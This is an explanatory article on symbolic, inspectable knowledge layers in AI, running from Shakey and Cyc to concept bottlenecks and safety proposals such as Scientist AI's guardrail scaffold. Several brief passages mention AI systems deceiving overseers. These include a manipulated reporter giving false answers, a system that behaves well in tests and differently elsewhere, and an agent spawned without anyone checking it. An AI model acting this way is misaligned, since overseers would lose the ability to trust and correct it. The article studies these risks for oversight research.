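# Symbolic knowledge representations as inspectable layers between perception and action in AI systems

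## What is a symbolic layer between perception and action?

In artificial intelligence, a symbolic layer is a set of human-readable symbols that carries information from the part of a system that perceives to the part that acts. The symbols can be named properties, facts in a logical notation, a graph of objects and their relations, or program code. Researchers who favour such layers want people to be able to see what a system has concluded about its surroundings, and to correct or veto it, before the system acts. The approach dates back to the mobile robots of the 1960s. It became less popular when neural networks trained on data outperformed hand-written systems, and it has returned largely because networks can now produce the symbols.

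Most current AI systems have no symbolic layer between perception and action. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. An automatic training procedure adjusts the constants in these operations over many examples until the outputs are correct. An image enters the network as a list of numbers, each stage turns one list into another, and the last stage produces an action or an answer. The intermediate values are called activations. The whole system is one function, a = π(x), where x is the input, a is the action, and π is the policy, the rule that determines what the system does in each situation.

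A symbolic layer splits the function from input to action into two parts. The perception part, g, turns the input into symbols, s = g(x), and the action part, f, uses the symbols to choose an action, a = f(s). In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and reward, the action part is the policy, which takes symbols as input instead of raw images.

A symbol is a mark whose meaning its users have agreed on, such as the word "person". Inside a machine, a symbol also serves as a surrogate for something outside it, which is how *What Is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) describes representations. The machine can work out consequences by reasoning about the surrogate instead of acting on the thing itself. A concept is a named property, object or relation that the layer can represent. A world-model is the part of a system's knowledge that it uses to predict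 what will happen, including the results of possible actions.

### A delivery robot in a hospital

Suppose a robot carries medicines and linen along hospital corridors. Its camera delivers an image of 640 by 480 pixels, each with three colour values, which makes 921,600 numbers. The perception part turns them into a few facts:

- `person(p1)`: the object labelled p1 is a person
- `in_path(p1)`: p1 is in the robot's path
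- `cart(c1)`: the object labelled c1 is a cart

The action part holds one rule: if there is any object x for which both `person(x)` and `in_path(x)` hold, stop; otherwise drive on.

Two images that yield the same facts now lead to the same action, whatever else differs between them. The colour of the floor cannot affect the robot's driving unless it first alters one of the facts. An engineer can also see from reading the rule that it fails to stop the robot for an abandoned cart. The rule's two concepts allow only four combinations for a single object, so the engineer can check them all. Twenty yes-or-no concepts allow more than a million, and at that scale people have to reason about the rules instead of checking every case.

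After a near miss, a technician can look up what the layer held at the time. If it held `in_path(p1)` without `person(p1)`, the perception part failed, perhaps by mistaking a crouching patient for furniture. If it held both and the robot kept driving, the action part failed. In the first case, the technician can set `person(p1)` to true and see whether the robot stops. The hospital can also delete a concept such as `wears_uniform(p1)`, so that the robot cannot give way to staff more readily than to patients, or require a named person's approval for any change to the stopping rule.

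A network that maps images straight to motor commands may carry the same information, but not in symbolic form. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes how ordinary networks entangle concepts in their internal values so thoroughly that tracing the influence of any single concept becomes intractable. The technician could record every activation during the near miss and still have no number that means "person" to look up or change.

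The layer also discards anything its concepts don't cover. A child running towards the corridor from a side room is not yet in the path, so this robot drives on even if the camera captured the child clearly. A readable name also doesn't guarantee that a symbol means what it appears to mean. The perception component might in practice report `person(p1)` for white coats, which is an example of the grounding problem.

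### Bottleneck, store and world-model

Designers have put symbolic layers into systems in three main arrangements, and a person's correction has a different reach in each.

In a concept bottleneck, the perception part recomputes the concepts for every input, and the action part receives only those concepts. Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, found such models about as accurate as standard networks on the tasks they tried. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how a user can correct a wrongly predicted concept by replacing it with its true value, from which the model then computes its output. In the hospital, that correction lasts for one camera frame. If p1 steps behind a linen cart, the next frame does not show p1, and the robot has no record that anyone is there.

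A concept store keeps its facts until something removes them. If a nurse enters `closed(corridor3)` at nine in the morning, the robot still avoids the corridor at noon. Errors persist too, so if the corridor reopens, the robot will keep taking the longer route until someone or something deletes the entry. The action part may also use information from outside the store. For example, it may combine a stored fact with a camera image that was never converted into symbols. Reading the store then shows only some of what shaped the action, and perhaps not the part that mattered.

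A world-model used for planning adds statements about consequences, such as "if the delivery robot enters the lift while a bed is inside, the bed cannot get out." Before moving, the system tries sequences of actions in the model and compares the predicted results with its goal. People can examine the plan before the robot carries it out, and they can dispute a prediction as well as a fact. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the meaning of "world-model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and lists uses that range from generative video models to learned simulators. Many of these predict in pixels or unlabelled numbers, so a world-model is not necessarily something people can read.

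All of these arrangements differ from post-hoc interpretability, which tries to explain a trained model that wasn't designed to be readable. For instance, a researcher might train a second, smaller model to tell from the activations of a robot's network whether a person is in view. If the second model succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the robot may not use it when it brakes, and editing the second model's answer doesn't change the robot's behaviour. In a symbolic layer, by contrast, the action component takes as input the same symbols that a person reads. Post-hoc methods still have a large practical advantage because they work on existing networks, including the most capable ones, and nobody has to fix a vocabulary beforehand.

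### Shakey, expert systems and Cyc

From 1966 to 1972, the Stanford Research Institute worked on Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera and touch sensors. Shakey combined a concept store with a world-model, and it already let people do most of what the hospital's technician wants to do. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports, describes a "model" of the surroundings as central to the software. The model was a store of logical statements. For example, `inroom(o1 r1)` meant that object o1 was in room r1, and `doorstatus(d1 open)` meant that door d1 was open. Each entity could also have a name that people would naturally use, such as "halldoor" for d1.

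An experimenter at a teletype could use four commands on this store. FETCH listed the facts that matched a pattern, such as everything in room r1. ASSERT added a fact, DELETE removed one, and REPLACE did both at once, for example when a closed door had been opened. Derived statements could become out of date. If the robot moved, a statement that it stood next to a box might no longer hold, but no routine updated that statement. The designers therefore attached to each derived statement the basic facts it depended on. When a program fetched the statement, the system checked that those facts were still in the store and deleted the statement if any were missing.

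Predictions came from a separate program, STRIPS, which described every action by three things: the conditions it needs, the facts it makes false and the facts it makes true. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, worked through a small case. The robot is in room R1, a box is in the adjacent room R2, door D1 connects the two, and the goal is to have a box in R1. STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the current facts and fails. It then looks for an action that would supply the missing fact and finds PUSHTHRU, pushing an object through a door. That action requires the robot to be in the same room as the box, so this becomes a goal in turn. GOTHRU, going through a door, would achieve it, and the conditions for GOTHRU already hold. The finished plan has two lines:

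1. GOTHRU(D1, R1, R2)
2. PUSHTHRU(BOX1, D1, R2, R1)

Anyone who knows the notation can check both lines before the robot moves. As the robot carried out the plan, a supervising program called PLANEX compared the facts with what the remaining steps required, so the robot could repeat or skip steps when something unexpected happened. Looking back two decades later, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) noted that researchers often cite STRIPS as the seminal framework for classical planning.

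Perception was Shakey's weak point, and its symbols were clean because the team had simplified its surroundings. They furnished its rooms with specially made blocks and wedges painted in uniform red, grey or white, chose floor tiles without visible markings, and lit the rooms to nearly eliminate shadows. In the project's own reports, the team called its step towards general vision "very small indeed".

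The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s mostly avoided this difficulty by having people type in the facts. MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections using about 450 rules, did as well as some specialists and considerably better than junior doctors. But people had to get each rule from an expert and keep the growing collection consistent, and the programs failed on cases just outside their field.

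Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, thought they broke down because they lacked common sense, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write common sense down. Its entries included "You have to be awake to eat". *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) reported that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten axioms. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) reported that the effort had reached 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of assertions.

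In principle, Cyc works very well as an inspectable store of knowledge. Lenat and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, ask whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. A logical program can derive that the person is smiling from that situation and six everyday rules, such as that people love their children and that a first step is a significant accomplishment. People can audit every inference and the source of every rule. The rules hold only by default, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof.

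A logic rich enough to express what people say to each other makes general reasoning extremely slow. Cyc's engineers worked around this with more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, many of which used their own redundant copies of the knowledge in other formats. Lenat recalls that the general theorem prover, kept as a last resort, had timed out on over a million queries in a row, and that the team had switched it off about ten years earlier. So even in Cyc, the machine often reasons with an assertion in a different format from the logical language in which people read it.

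In *Cyc*, an essay written as the project's obituary, Liu reports that it accumulated 30 million rules at a cost of 200 million dollars, and finds no evidence that it achieved general intelligence. That verdict is harsher than Lenat's own, but Lenat had predicted that a large enough base of common sense would let the system go on to learn by reading, and it did not. Individual rules were cheap, at less than seven dollars each, but the project never had enough of them.

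### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 1991 paper, *Intelligence without representation*, that robots do better without a central description of the world. The world changes while a robot builds one, and errors in it carry over to every later step. Worse, when researchers give a program symbols such as BOX1, they have already done the hard part themselves, which is deciding what in the scene matters. Brooks's own robots ran several simple behaviours at once, each tied closely to the sensors, and sensed the world again whenever they needed information.

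The argument is persuasive in the hospital example. A robot with a ring of distance sensors that stops whenever anything comes within half a metre doesn't need `person(p1)`, and it will also stop for the abandoned cart. But it cannot distinguish a nurse from a curtain, and nobody can inspect it afterwards to find out what kind of object it detected.

Brooks rejected only some kinds of internal representation. A 2020 retrospective that shares his paper's title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his later reply to critics who thought he rejected them all. He objected to the traditional assumption that a machine needs an objective model made of individual entities, tracked over time and matched one to one with things in the world. The label p1 is such an entity, so this narrower objection still applies to the hospital robot.

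A mathematical result helps show how widely the objection applies. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it performs within a fixed margin of the best possible on a sufficiently varied set of goals, including ones that take several steps. The proof shows how an observer can recover this model by giving the agent different goals and watching which actions it chooses. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes that assumption and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

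Brooks aimed at the competence of insects, and the theorem does not apply to a robot that only wanders about and avoids walls. But it implies that a machine that must handle many different tasks will have a world-model, however engineers build it. That model is encoded in the policy, where no one can read it without a procedure for extracting it. Engineers can still decide whether any of the machine's world-model takes a form that people can inspect.

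### From written symbols to learned ones

Handwritten symbols survived Brooks's criticism, but learned networks later displaced them, especially after 2012, when large collections of labelled images and fast graphics processors made the networks much better at vision than any earlier method. The networks learned from examples what nobody had managed to write down. Even Lenat and Marcus, who argue for the symbolic approach, allow that English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. A network can learn to recognize cats from photographs without being given a definition. Once a single training run could shape every step from pixels to output, an intermediate stage of human words seemed likely to lose information, and most of the field dropped it.

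The same progress removed the obstacles that had held Shakey and Cyc back. A trained network can detect a person in an ordinary corridor, with shadows and patterned floors, and fill in `person(p1)`, whereas Shakey needed painted furniture. Building the vocabulary also takes less human labour than it did for Cyc, whose staff wrote and checked axioms by hand for four decades. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes an existing method in which a language model proposes a list of concepts, a filter prunes it, and a further training step ties each remaining concept to images, without a person labelling examples for each concept.

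When a system learns its concepts from data, programmers no longer write the rules that produce its symbols. A programmer at the Stanford Research Institute who wanted to know why `doorstatus(d1 open)` appeared in the store could read the routine that put it there. A learned concept has a name and a pattern that training found in the data, and someone has to check whether the two match.

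## What designs have AI safety researchers proposed?

Most safety researchers who want a symbolic layer are planning for AI systems that will know more than the people overseeing them. Their proposals differ in what the symbols are, who or what writes them, what acts on them, and what people inspect or approve. In four of the main designs, the system uses the symbols to do its work. Steven Byrnes and a group led by Subbarao Kambhampati instead accept that a system may compute in a form nobody can read, and want symbols to help people interpret it or talk to it.

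### Drexler's graphs of learned vectors

Eric Drexler, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued in 2022 that AI systems will probably store much of their knowledge in "quasilinguistic neural representations", and that safety researchers should make use of this. Such a representation is a graph, a set of nodes joined by links, that describes how things relate, as a sentence does. Each node carries an embedding instead of a word. An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds, which training adjusts so that similar things get similar lists.

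In the hospital, a report that the floor by the lift is slippery might become three linked nodes, for the floor, the lift and the slipperiness. The embedding on the slipperiness node could distinguish spilled water from fresh polish without a word for either. Drexler gives the example of faces. A typical face embedding has on the order of 100 dimensions, and the differences between similar faces are very hard to put into words.

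Training produces these graphs, and systems keep them in large external stores that many agents share. Drexler expects such stores because keeping every detail inside a network is wasteful. One large language model could recite the first 824 digits of pi, and he finds it implausible that a giant network is a good place to store such details. Networks could hold skills and common sense and look up the rest. By early 2022 several systems already retrieved passages of text, and one from DeepMind performed about as well as GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, while using a twenty-fifth as many. Graphs of embeddings would be the next step after stored text. The networks that act would retrieve entries by similarity and compute with both the links and the vectors, for instance to merge two accounts of the same accident.

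Drexler expects people to be able to understand much of a knowledge representation built from nodes and links, because a node or small group of nodes will usually stand for one thing and the links will combine these into larger statements. Software could translate many entries into English, though some meaning would be lost.

A store could also help a system learn what people value. The system would read history, fiction, legal codes and court records, and learn to predict what reactions people would report to a described action. Other systems could then consult this model of human concerns when choosing what to do. Drexler grants that what people say differs from what they think, and that the proposal doesn't settle how the two relate.

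The argument about correction seems the strongest. If each rule has its own separate entry, a person can edit it directly, and the change reaches every agent that uses the store, whatever those agents have experienced or been rewarded for. But Drexler also allows networks to absorb parts of the store through training, so that they don't have to look up common knowledge each time. An edit won't reach an absorbed copy until someone retrains the network. The proposal also describes people revising entries, but it doesn't include a step in which they approve an entry before agents use it.

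Drexler admits that the content could be opaque. In the worst case he thinks plausible, people could tell that an entry is about stars rather than molecules, but little more. A technician might learn that an entry is about corridor 3 but not know whether it means the corridor is closed.

An early critic raised a broader objection: if engineers force a learning system to store its knowledge in simple, readable graphs and it still performs as well as an unrestricted system, the computation that nobody understood is probably still happening in the parts they left unrestricted. Training will keep pushing it there as long as it is useful. Drexler replied that designers can decide where knowledge and computing power go. An agent that cleans houses does not need advanced physics, and its designers can give it enough resources for its task without giving it vastly more. This is a good answer for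 narrow agents, but it is less convincing for a system that does original research, because nobody knows in advance how much knowledge and computing power such a system needs.

### Architectures that are readable from the start

A 2023 framework for "inherently interpretable architectures" goes further than Drexler's proposal. People would read the structure in which the system actually computes, with no intelligent translator in between. The contrast is with proposals to train such a translator, a second model called a reporter, to answer questions about what the first one knows. The reporter could be manipulated, and people would then get false answers. If the system computes on a graph that people can read, any attempt to deceive them must also appear in the graph.

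The symbols in this framework are concepts that the system forms by discarding detail. One candidate method for forming them is the discrete autoencoder. One network compresses an image into a few codes from a fixed list, a second network tries to rebuild the image from those codes, and training adjusts both until the rebuilt image is close to the original. The codes are separate units, like words, but they have no labels, so someone still has to work out what each one stands for, such as that code 212 means a wheelchair.

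The group also considers how much detail a system's description of the world should discard. A system trained to predict its own next description can score well with a crude one in which hardly anything changes, while a system trained to predict the next state of the world itself benefits from keeping every detail, down to the pattern on the floor tiles. The group suggests letting the system's current goal set the level of detail, much as attention does in people.

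These researchers put some hope in the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that sufficiently capable systems tend to arrive at similar concepts. If it is true, a machine's concepts would resemble human ones without special effort from its designers. But John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who developed the hypothesis, disputes that people can tell what a symbol represents from a readable label.

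Separate modules, each with its own function, act on the symbols. An engineer can therefore trace an output back through the intermediate results to the module that caused it, and learning tends to change only one module at a time.

People in effect approve the system's growth. Researchers start with a small system that they definitely understand and enlarge it slightly. Before training the enlarged system, they predict what it will learn and how quickly, given its data, objective and training time. If the prediction fails, they go back to the theory before enlarging the system again. They take smaller steps as its abilities approach those of people. The group expects much of the predictive power to come from understanding the training data.

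They also set a high standard for understanding. Suppose a father tells his son that faulty wiring burned down their house. The son now knows the cause, but only the father understands how bad wiring leads to a fire. Similarly, a technician who reads that `closed(corridor3)` caused a detour knows the cause but lacks understanding until she can also foresee what else that entry will change.

The framework is aspirational, and its proponents expect obstacles. Some conversion between the machine's mathematics and a readable form may be unavoidable, and a machine that thought in human language might lack flexibility or precision. They leave open how much direct access is feasible. The rule about predictions would also make progress slower than at companies that train a larger network first and study it afterwards.

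### Agents that keep their knowledge in text

Designers can build inspectable layers faster with language models, since these already read and write symbols that people understand. Brendon Wong, who develops software for organising knowledge, proposes building agents from separate components for planning, execution and long-term memory. The components exchange messages in ordinary language, and perhaps later in structured data that people can read. Designers limit how fast the components can exchange messages. Each component can be a person, a conventional program, or a language model with little memory and few permitted actions.

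In a hospital robot built this way, one model might read the stored notes and write, "Take the linen to ward 4 by corridor 2, because corridor 3 is closed." A second model would compare the plan with the hospital's written rules, and a third would turn the approved plan into driving commands. A porter could read the plan at any point and cross out a step or correct the note about the corridor.

Drexler had earlier sketched a similar division of labour, which he called an open agency, with separate processes for setting goals, proposing plans, judging them and carrying them out. David Shapiro, another early advocate, wanted such systems to keep a written statement of human values, with many examples to clarify what each value means.

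Wong describes the result as "essentially fully interpretable and corrigible by design", where corrigible means open to correction. That claim is too strong, because people can read everything that passes between the components but can't read the network that processes the text inside each model. If the planner writes that it avoids corridor 3 because the corridor is closed, that may not be why it chose the other route. Wong acknowledges part of the problem and wants checks on the models' reasoning and plans at every level.

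Harmless components can also combine into a dangerous system. In one thought experiment, a user asks a very capable language model with no goals of its own for help with a task, and it recommends running a program that calls the model repeatedly. Running the program creates an agent that nobody designed or checked. Readable messages help only if someone, or some reliable program, examines them before the system acts on them. Even so, this proposal is the closest to existing products, since many coding agents already keep their plans and notes in text files.

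### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a more radical separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would explain and predict the world but have no goals. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with 40 million dollars from philanthropic backers, according to the magazine article *How to keep AI in check?* (Be Giant, November 2026). LawZero aims to avoid the danger that systems trained to imitate people and optimise for outcomes "can quietly become goal-directed" (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026).

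The symbols are statements that are either true or false, in natural language, mathematics or code. A world-model generates theories, which are sets of statements linked as causes and effects. An inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer Y to a question X. Using statements lets the system separate the probability of an event from the probability of a particular wording. An ordinary language model might give a low probability to the exact sentence "corridor 3 is closed" because there are many other ways to say it, even when the corridor is almost certainly closed. Statements also let the system score a whole argument by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps are true.

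The system weighs theories by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The last term is the prior, the weight a theory gets before the data come in, and it falls exponentially with the theory's length in bits. A longer theory therefore has to fit the data much better to end up with the same weight as a shorter one. To answer a question, the system takes a weighted average over all the plausible theories. Suppose two theories explain a hospital robot's braking records equally well. In the first, the brakes are sound and a wet ramp is safe. In the second, the brakes fail when wet, and using the ramp has a 10 per cent chance of hurting someone. If the theories have equal weights, the system estimates a 5 per cent chance of injury, whereas a system that used only the first theory would estimate none.

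*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design further. Its first stage, contextualization, serves as the perception part. It turns each source into statements and separates what someone claimed from what is true. If a nurse writes that corridor 3 is closed, the data record that a nurse wrote this at nine o'clock. "Corridor 3 is closed" is a separate statement, and the system has to estimate its probability, allowing for the possibility that the nurse was mistaken or lying. Only measurements, executed computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. This is meant to make the system explain human goals and deceptions rather than copy them.

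A neural network called the Predictor can then answer a question in two ways. It can give a probability directly, which is fast but may be inconsistent with its other answers. It can also use relevant statements proposed by a second model, the Explainer, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor judges whether these statements are true and averages its answers over several sets of them. LawZero describes this pair as "a generator held accountable by a neutral estimator". The system can return the statements with its answer, and a user can ask for more detail about any of them.

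The Predictor takes no actions. A layer of ordinary, auditable code, called the scaffold, controls how its answers are used and can also use the Predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before releasing an answer or permitting an action, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much this would raise the risk of a specified harm compared with doing nothing. It measures the risk in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so an action that raises the probability of harm from 1 to 10 per cent raises the log-odds from about −4.6 to −2.2, an increase of 2.4. If the increase exceeds a fixed threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer or blocks the action. People set the threshold and audit the scaffold, but they don't have to approve individual statements.

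How much people can learn from the statements depends on the kind of theory the world-model produces. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that the preference for short theories will favour compact causal explanations of the kind scientists write. Limited computing power should also help. Nobody can predict the behaviour of a large molecule directly from quantum physics, so a system with finite resources will prefer the theories of chemistry. But as a last resort, the world-model may offer a "theory" that consists of the constants of another neural network. It is likely to do this for the appearance of a cat, which Lenat and Marcus thought English might be unable to express.

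Bengio's group also concedes that the Predictor's quick answers will mostly remain uninterpretable, comparing them to a physicist's instinct for how water will flow, which the physicist may be unable to put into words. When the Predictor answers directly, it produces no readable statements between the question and the probability. Even in the slower mode, people can read which statements the system considered, but not how the network arrived at each one's probability.

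Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. This is their main safety result, and it does not depend on anyone reading the statements. To cause serious harm with the guardrail in place, a Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few of the networks that training could start from have such a pattern. Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so nothing steers the network towards that pattern. The result does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or deliberate misuse.

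It also relies on contextualization, for which the group specifies requirements but no finished algorithm. This is a large gap, because someone would have to sort an enormous body of text into claims and facts, and any claim mislabeled as a fact would corrupt the evidence the Predictor learns from. In 2025, Bengio's group noted that researchers had tried the relevant methods for generating theories only in specific domains, with short theories and networks much smaller than the leading models.

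LawZero now has the means to try its design. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company Nvidia, which it expects to use to train and evaluate core components at scale. LawZero (2026) also reported that Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars on 16 September. The 2025 plan also included a guardrail that could be built sooner, by further training an existing leading model to generate explanatory hypotheses. This version would offer weaker assurances because it starts from a model that has already learned to imitate people.

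### A reference model for reading other systems

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI might come to resemble the brain, expects the most capable systems to build their own world-models from unlabelled numbers. These could grow to terabytes and contain concepts that no human has thought of. Byrnes wants people to have a large, open-source world-model of their own, with clear, unambiguous labels, to help them interpret the systems' models.

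The idea began with Cyc, the handwritten store of common sense. In *Let's buy out Cyc, for use in AGI interpretability systems?*, Byrnes suggested paying Cyc's owners to release it to researchers. He agreed with critics that Cyc would never become an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human mental abilities), but thought this didn't matter for interpretability. A later funding proposal, *A better open-source human-legible world-model*, was not tied to Cyc. People could write the model's entries, or machine learning could produce them if it did the job better.

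Byrnes gives three uses for the model:

- It could provide a starting point for an AI's own world-model, so that the AI would not have to learn everything from scratch. He worries about the period when a newly trained system can already make plans but people have not yet shaped what it wants. He is unsure whether such a starting point is possible.
- It could supply labels. Cyc gives a separate name to each meaning of an ambiguous word. Researchers could take labelled examples of each concept and look for patterns in a network's activations that tend to appear with it.
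- It could serve as a reference for deeper comparison. Researchers would look for places where the structure of the AI's model matches the structure of the readable one, and infer that both describe the same part of the world.

The labels alone would give weak evidence. A pattern that appears whenever the robot sees a nurse might stand for nurses, for uniforms or for the ward where nurses work. Comparing structures could settle some of these cases. If the pattern connects to patterns for shifts, patients and medicines as "nurse" does in the readable model, it is less likely to stand for uniforms. The funding proposal suggests an automated tool to match entries with the internal variables of a language model such as GPT-3, and predicts that the matches will be fuzzy, with several entries corresponding to several variables.

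The AI acts on the readable model only in the first use. In the others, people inspect the matches, and what they learn is only as good as the matching. Byrnes rates the project three stars out of five. He sees perhaps a 50 per cent chance that future programmers would not use even an excellent model, or would find it only marginally better than a mediocre one. He gives five stars to the harder problem of proving anything about what the entries in a learned world-model mean.

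Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI would use a readable world-model to prove limits on what a system will do. The safety researcher Thane Ruthenis hopes to have a machine write a standalone world-model that people can read.

### Symbols as a shared language

The most modest proposal is to use symbols for communication between people and AI systems. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that an AI system needs symbols to explain itself and take advice. They leave open whether a capable system must also reason in symbols. Without symbols, people and machines would have to exchange images, videos and recorded movements, which quickly becomes exhausting. For example, showing a robot fifty clips of good and bad routes is a poor substitute for telling it to keep out of corridor 3 during visiting hours.

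In one proposed design, a system can make decisions entirely with internal models that people can't read, but it also has a symbolic interface beside them. People choose the interface's vocabulary, because concepts that a machine invents for efficiency may not match any that people use. For each concept, someone supplies positive and negative examples to train a classifier to recognise it. People then inspect explanations and give advice, which the system translates into a form its internal models can use.

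One of the group's projects explains decisions that come from an opaque model or simulator. Suppose the hospital robot takes the ramp and a porter asks why it didn't take the lift. The program tries the lift in many simulated situations and records which of the porter's concepts hold each time. If the robot can enter the lift only when `lift_empty` is true, the program infers that the lift must be empty for the robot to enter, and reports this to the porter. STRIPS attached the same kind of condition to each action, but this program infers the condition from samples. It also attaches a level of uncertainty, because the classifiers make mistakes and the samples may be too few. If the available concepts don't yield an explanation, the program can conclude that the vocabulary is incomplete and request more concepts.

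Another of their systems, EXPAND, passes information from people to the machine instead. While the machine learns a task by trial and reward, a person judges its actions and names the objects that matter. An object detector then marks the regions those objects occupy in the image, so the person doesn't have to outline them on every frame. The machine still learns from pixels, but it now has guidance about which ones are relevant.

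Kambhampati and colleagues expect the vocabulary to remain a problem. If a system assumes its list of concepts is complete but the right one is missing, it may explain a person's advice with the wrong concept. For machines that surpass human experts, there may be no adequate human concept, and the machine might have to teach people new ones, as a tutoring program does.

### Computing with symbols or reporting in them

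Researchers disagree mainly about whether the system must compute with the symbols or can merely use them to report on its behavior. Like other post-hoc explanations, these reports can be wrong about why the system acted. If a separate program writes `person(p1)` to explain why the hospital robot stopped in an empty corridor, the robot may have stopped for some other reason.

People can still test a program's explanation of a robot's behavior. If the explanation is that the robot enters the lift only when the lift is empty, the porter can put a bed inside and see whether the robot enters. A few such trials would expose a careless explanation, but not a system that behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere, which is the case that worries Bengio and many other safety researchers. To detect such a system, people would need access to what it actually uses to make decisions.

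The four designs that compute with symbols only partly offer such access. The embeddings in Drexler's stores can hold content that no one can translate. A language-model agent's written plans pass through networks that people can't read, and Scientist AI can skip its explanatory statements. The 2023 framework rules out such gaps in principle, but its proponents don't know how far a working system could meet that standard. In each case, the designers face the temptation to add a channel for information that doesn't fit the symbols, because it will often make the system more capable.

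Kambhampati's interface and Byrnes's reference model avoid that drawback because they only report on the original system, which can still use whatever representation works best. A hospital could add an explanation program to a robot it already owns, but it would probably have to replace the software that drives the robot to make it act only on entries that staff can read and correct.

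## How can an agent be made to act only on named concepts?

The most direct way is to give the part of the agent that chooses actions only named concepts as input, as a concept bottleneck does. Researchers had built early versions by 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary networks soon outperformed them. Koh and colleagues studied concept bottlenecks systematically for image classification in 2020, and others have since used them in agents that play video games.

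### Training a concept bottleneck

Suppose there are k concepts. The perception part g turns an input x, such as an image, into k numbers, ĉ = g(x), and the part f turns those numbers into an output, ŷ = f(ĉ). Each training example contains an input, the true values c of its concepts, and the correct output y. The concept loss, L_C, measures how far ĉ is from c, and the task loss, L_Y, measures how far ŷ is from y. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues compare three ways to reduce the two losses:

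- Independent training teaches g to predict the concepts from images and separately teaches f to predict the output from the true concepts. f doesn't encounter g's mistakes until the finished parts are joined.
- Sequential training teaches g first and then trains f on g's predictions, so f can adapt to the mistakes g tends to make.
- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise L_Y + λL_C, where the number λ sets how much accurate concepts count.

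Joint training produces an ordinary network whose intermediate values have no set meaning when λ is zero, and it behaves like sequential training when λ is very large.

The effect on accuracy depended on the task. Koh and colleagues graded arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays through ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. On a scale from 0 to 3, the joint and sequential models had a typical error of 0.418, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also identified 200 species of birds through 112 concepts, such as wing colour. The joint model got 19.9 per cent of the bird photographs wrong and the other two about 24 per cent, against 17.5 per cent for an ordinary network. Radiologists use the same ten knee concepts to assign the grade, so that list omits little relevant information, while the list of bird attributes probably omits more.

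The bottleneck reduced errors when image backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's error rose to 62.7 per cent, while the joint model's was 48.2 per cent. Several species share each concept, so each concept appeared against several backgrounds during training, and g was less likely to learn to rely on any of them.

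In reinforcement learning, nobody supplies the correct action for each situation. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a version that replaces the task loss with a reinforcement learning loss, L_RL, which favours actions that lead to more reward. Training minimises L_RL + λL_C. The policy is still π(s) = f(g(s)), where s is the state of the game or the robot's surroundings.

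### Correcting one concept value

Suppose a patient is crouching in front of the hospital robot. The perception part gives `person` a value of 0.2 and `in_path` a value of 0.9, where 1 means certainly true. The action part computes a stopping score,

z = 4 × person + 3 × in_path − 5,

and stops the robot if z is above zero. Here z = 0.8 + 2.7 − 5 = −1.5, so the robot drives on. A technician who sees the camera image changes `person` to 1. The score becomes 4 + 2.7 − 5 = 1.7, and the robot stops. This change is an intervention. The technician hasn't retrained anything, and nothing else in the image can override the correction because f has no other input.

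The same frame shows why λ matters. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the original score into an 18 per cent probability of stopping. If each loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the task loss is 1.70 and the concept loss is 1.71, nearly all of it from `person`. The error in `person` makes up about half the total loss when λ = 1, but adds only 0.02 when λ = 0.01. Training with the smaller λ therefore does little to make `person` track people if some other use of that number produces the right action.

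Koh and colleagues found this effect in the x-ray models. With the usual settings, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with a radiologist's values cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, replacing predicted concepts with true ones slightly increased the error. Independent training gave the best results once all ten concepts were correct, though it did slightly worse than the other methods without corrections. A hospital that expects staff to correct concepts often might still choose it.

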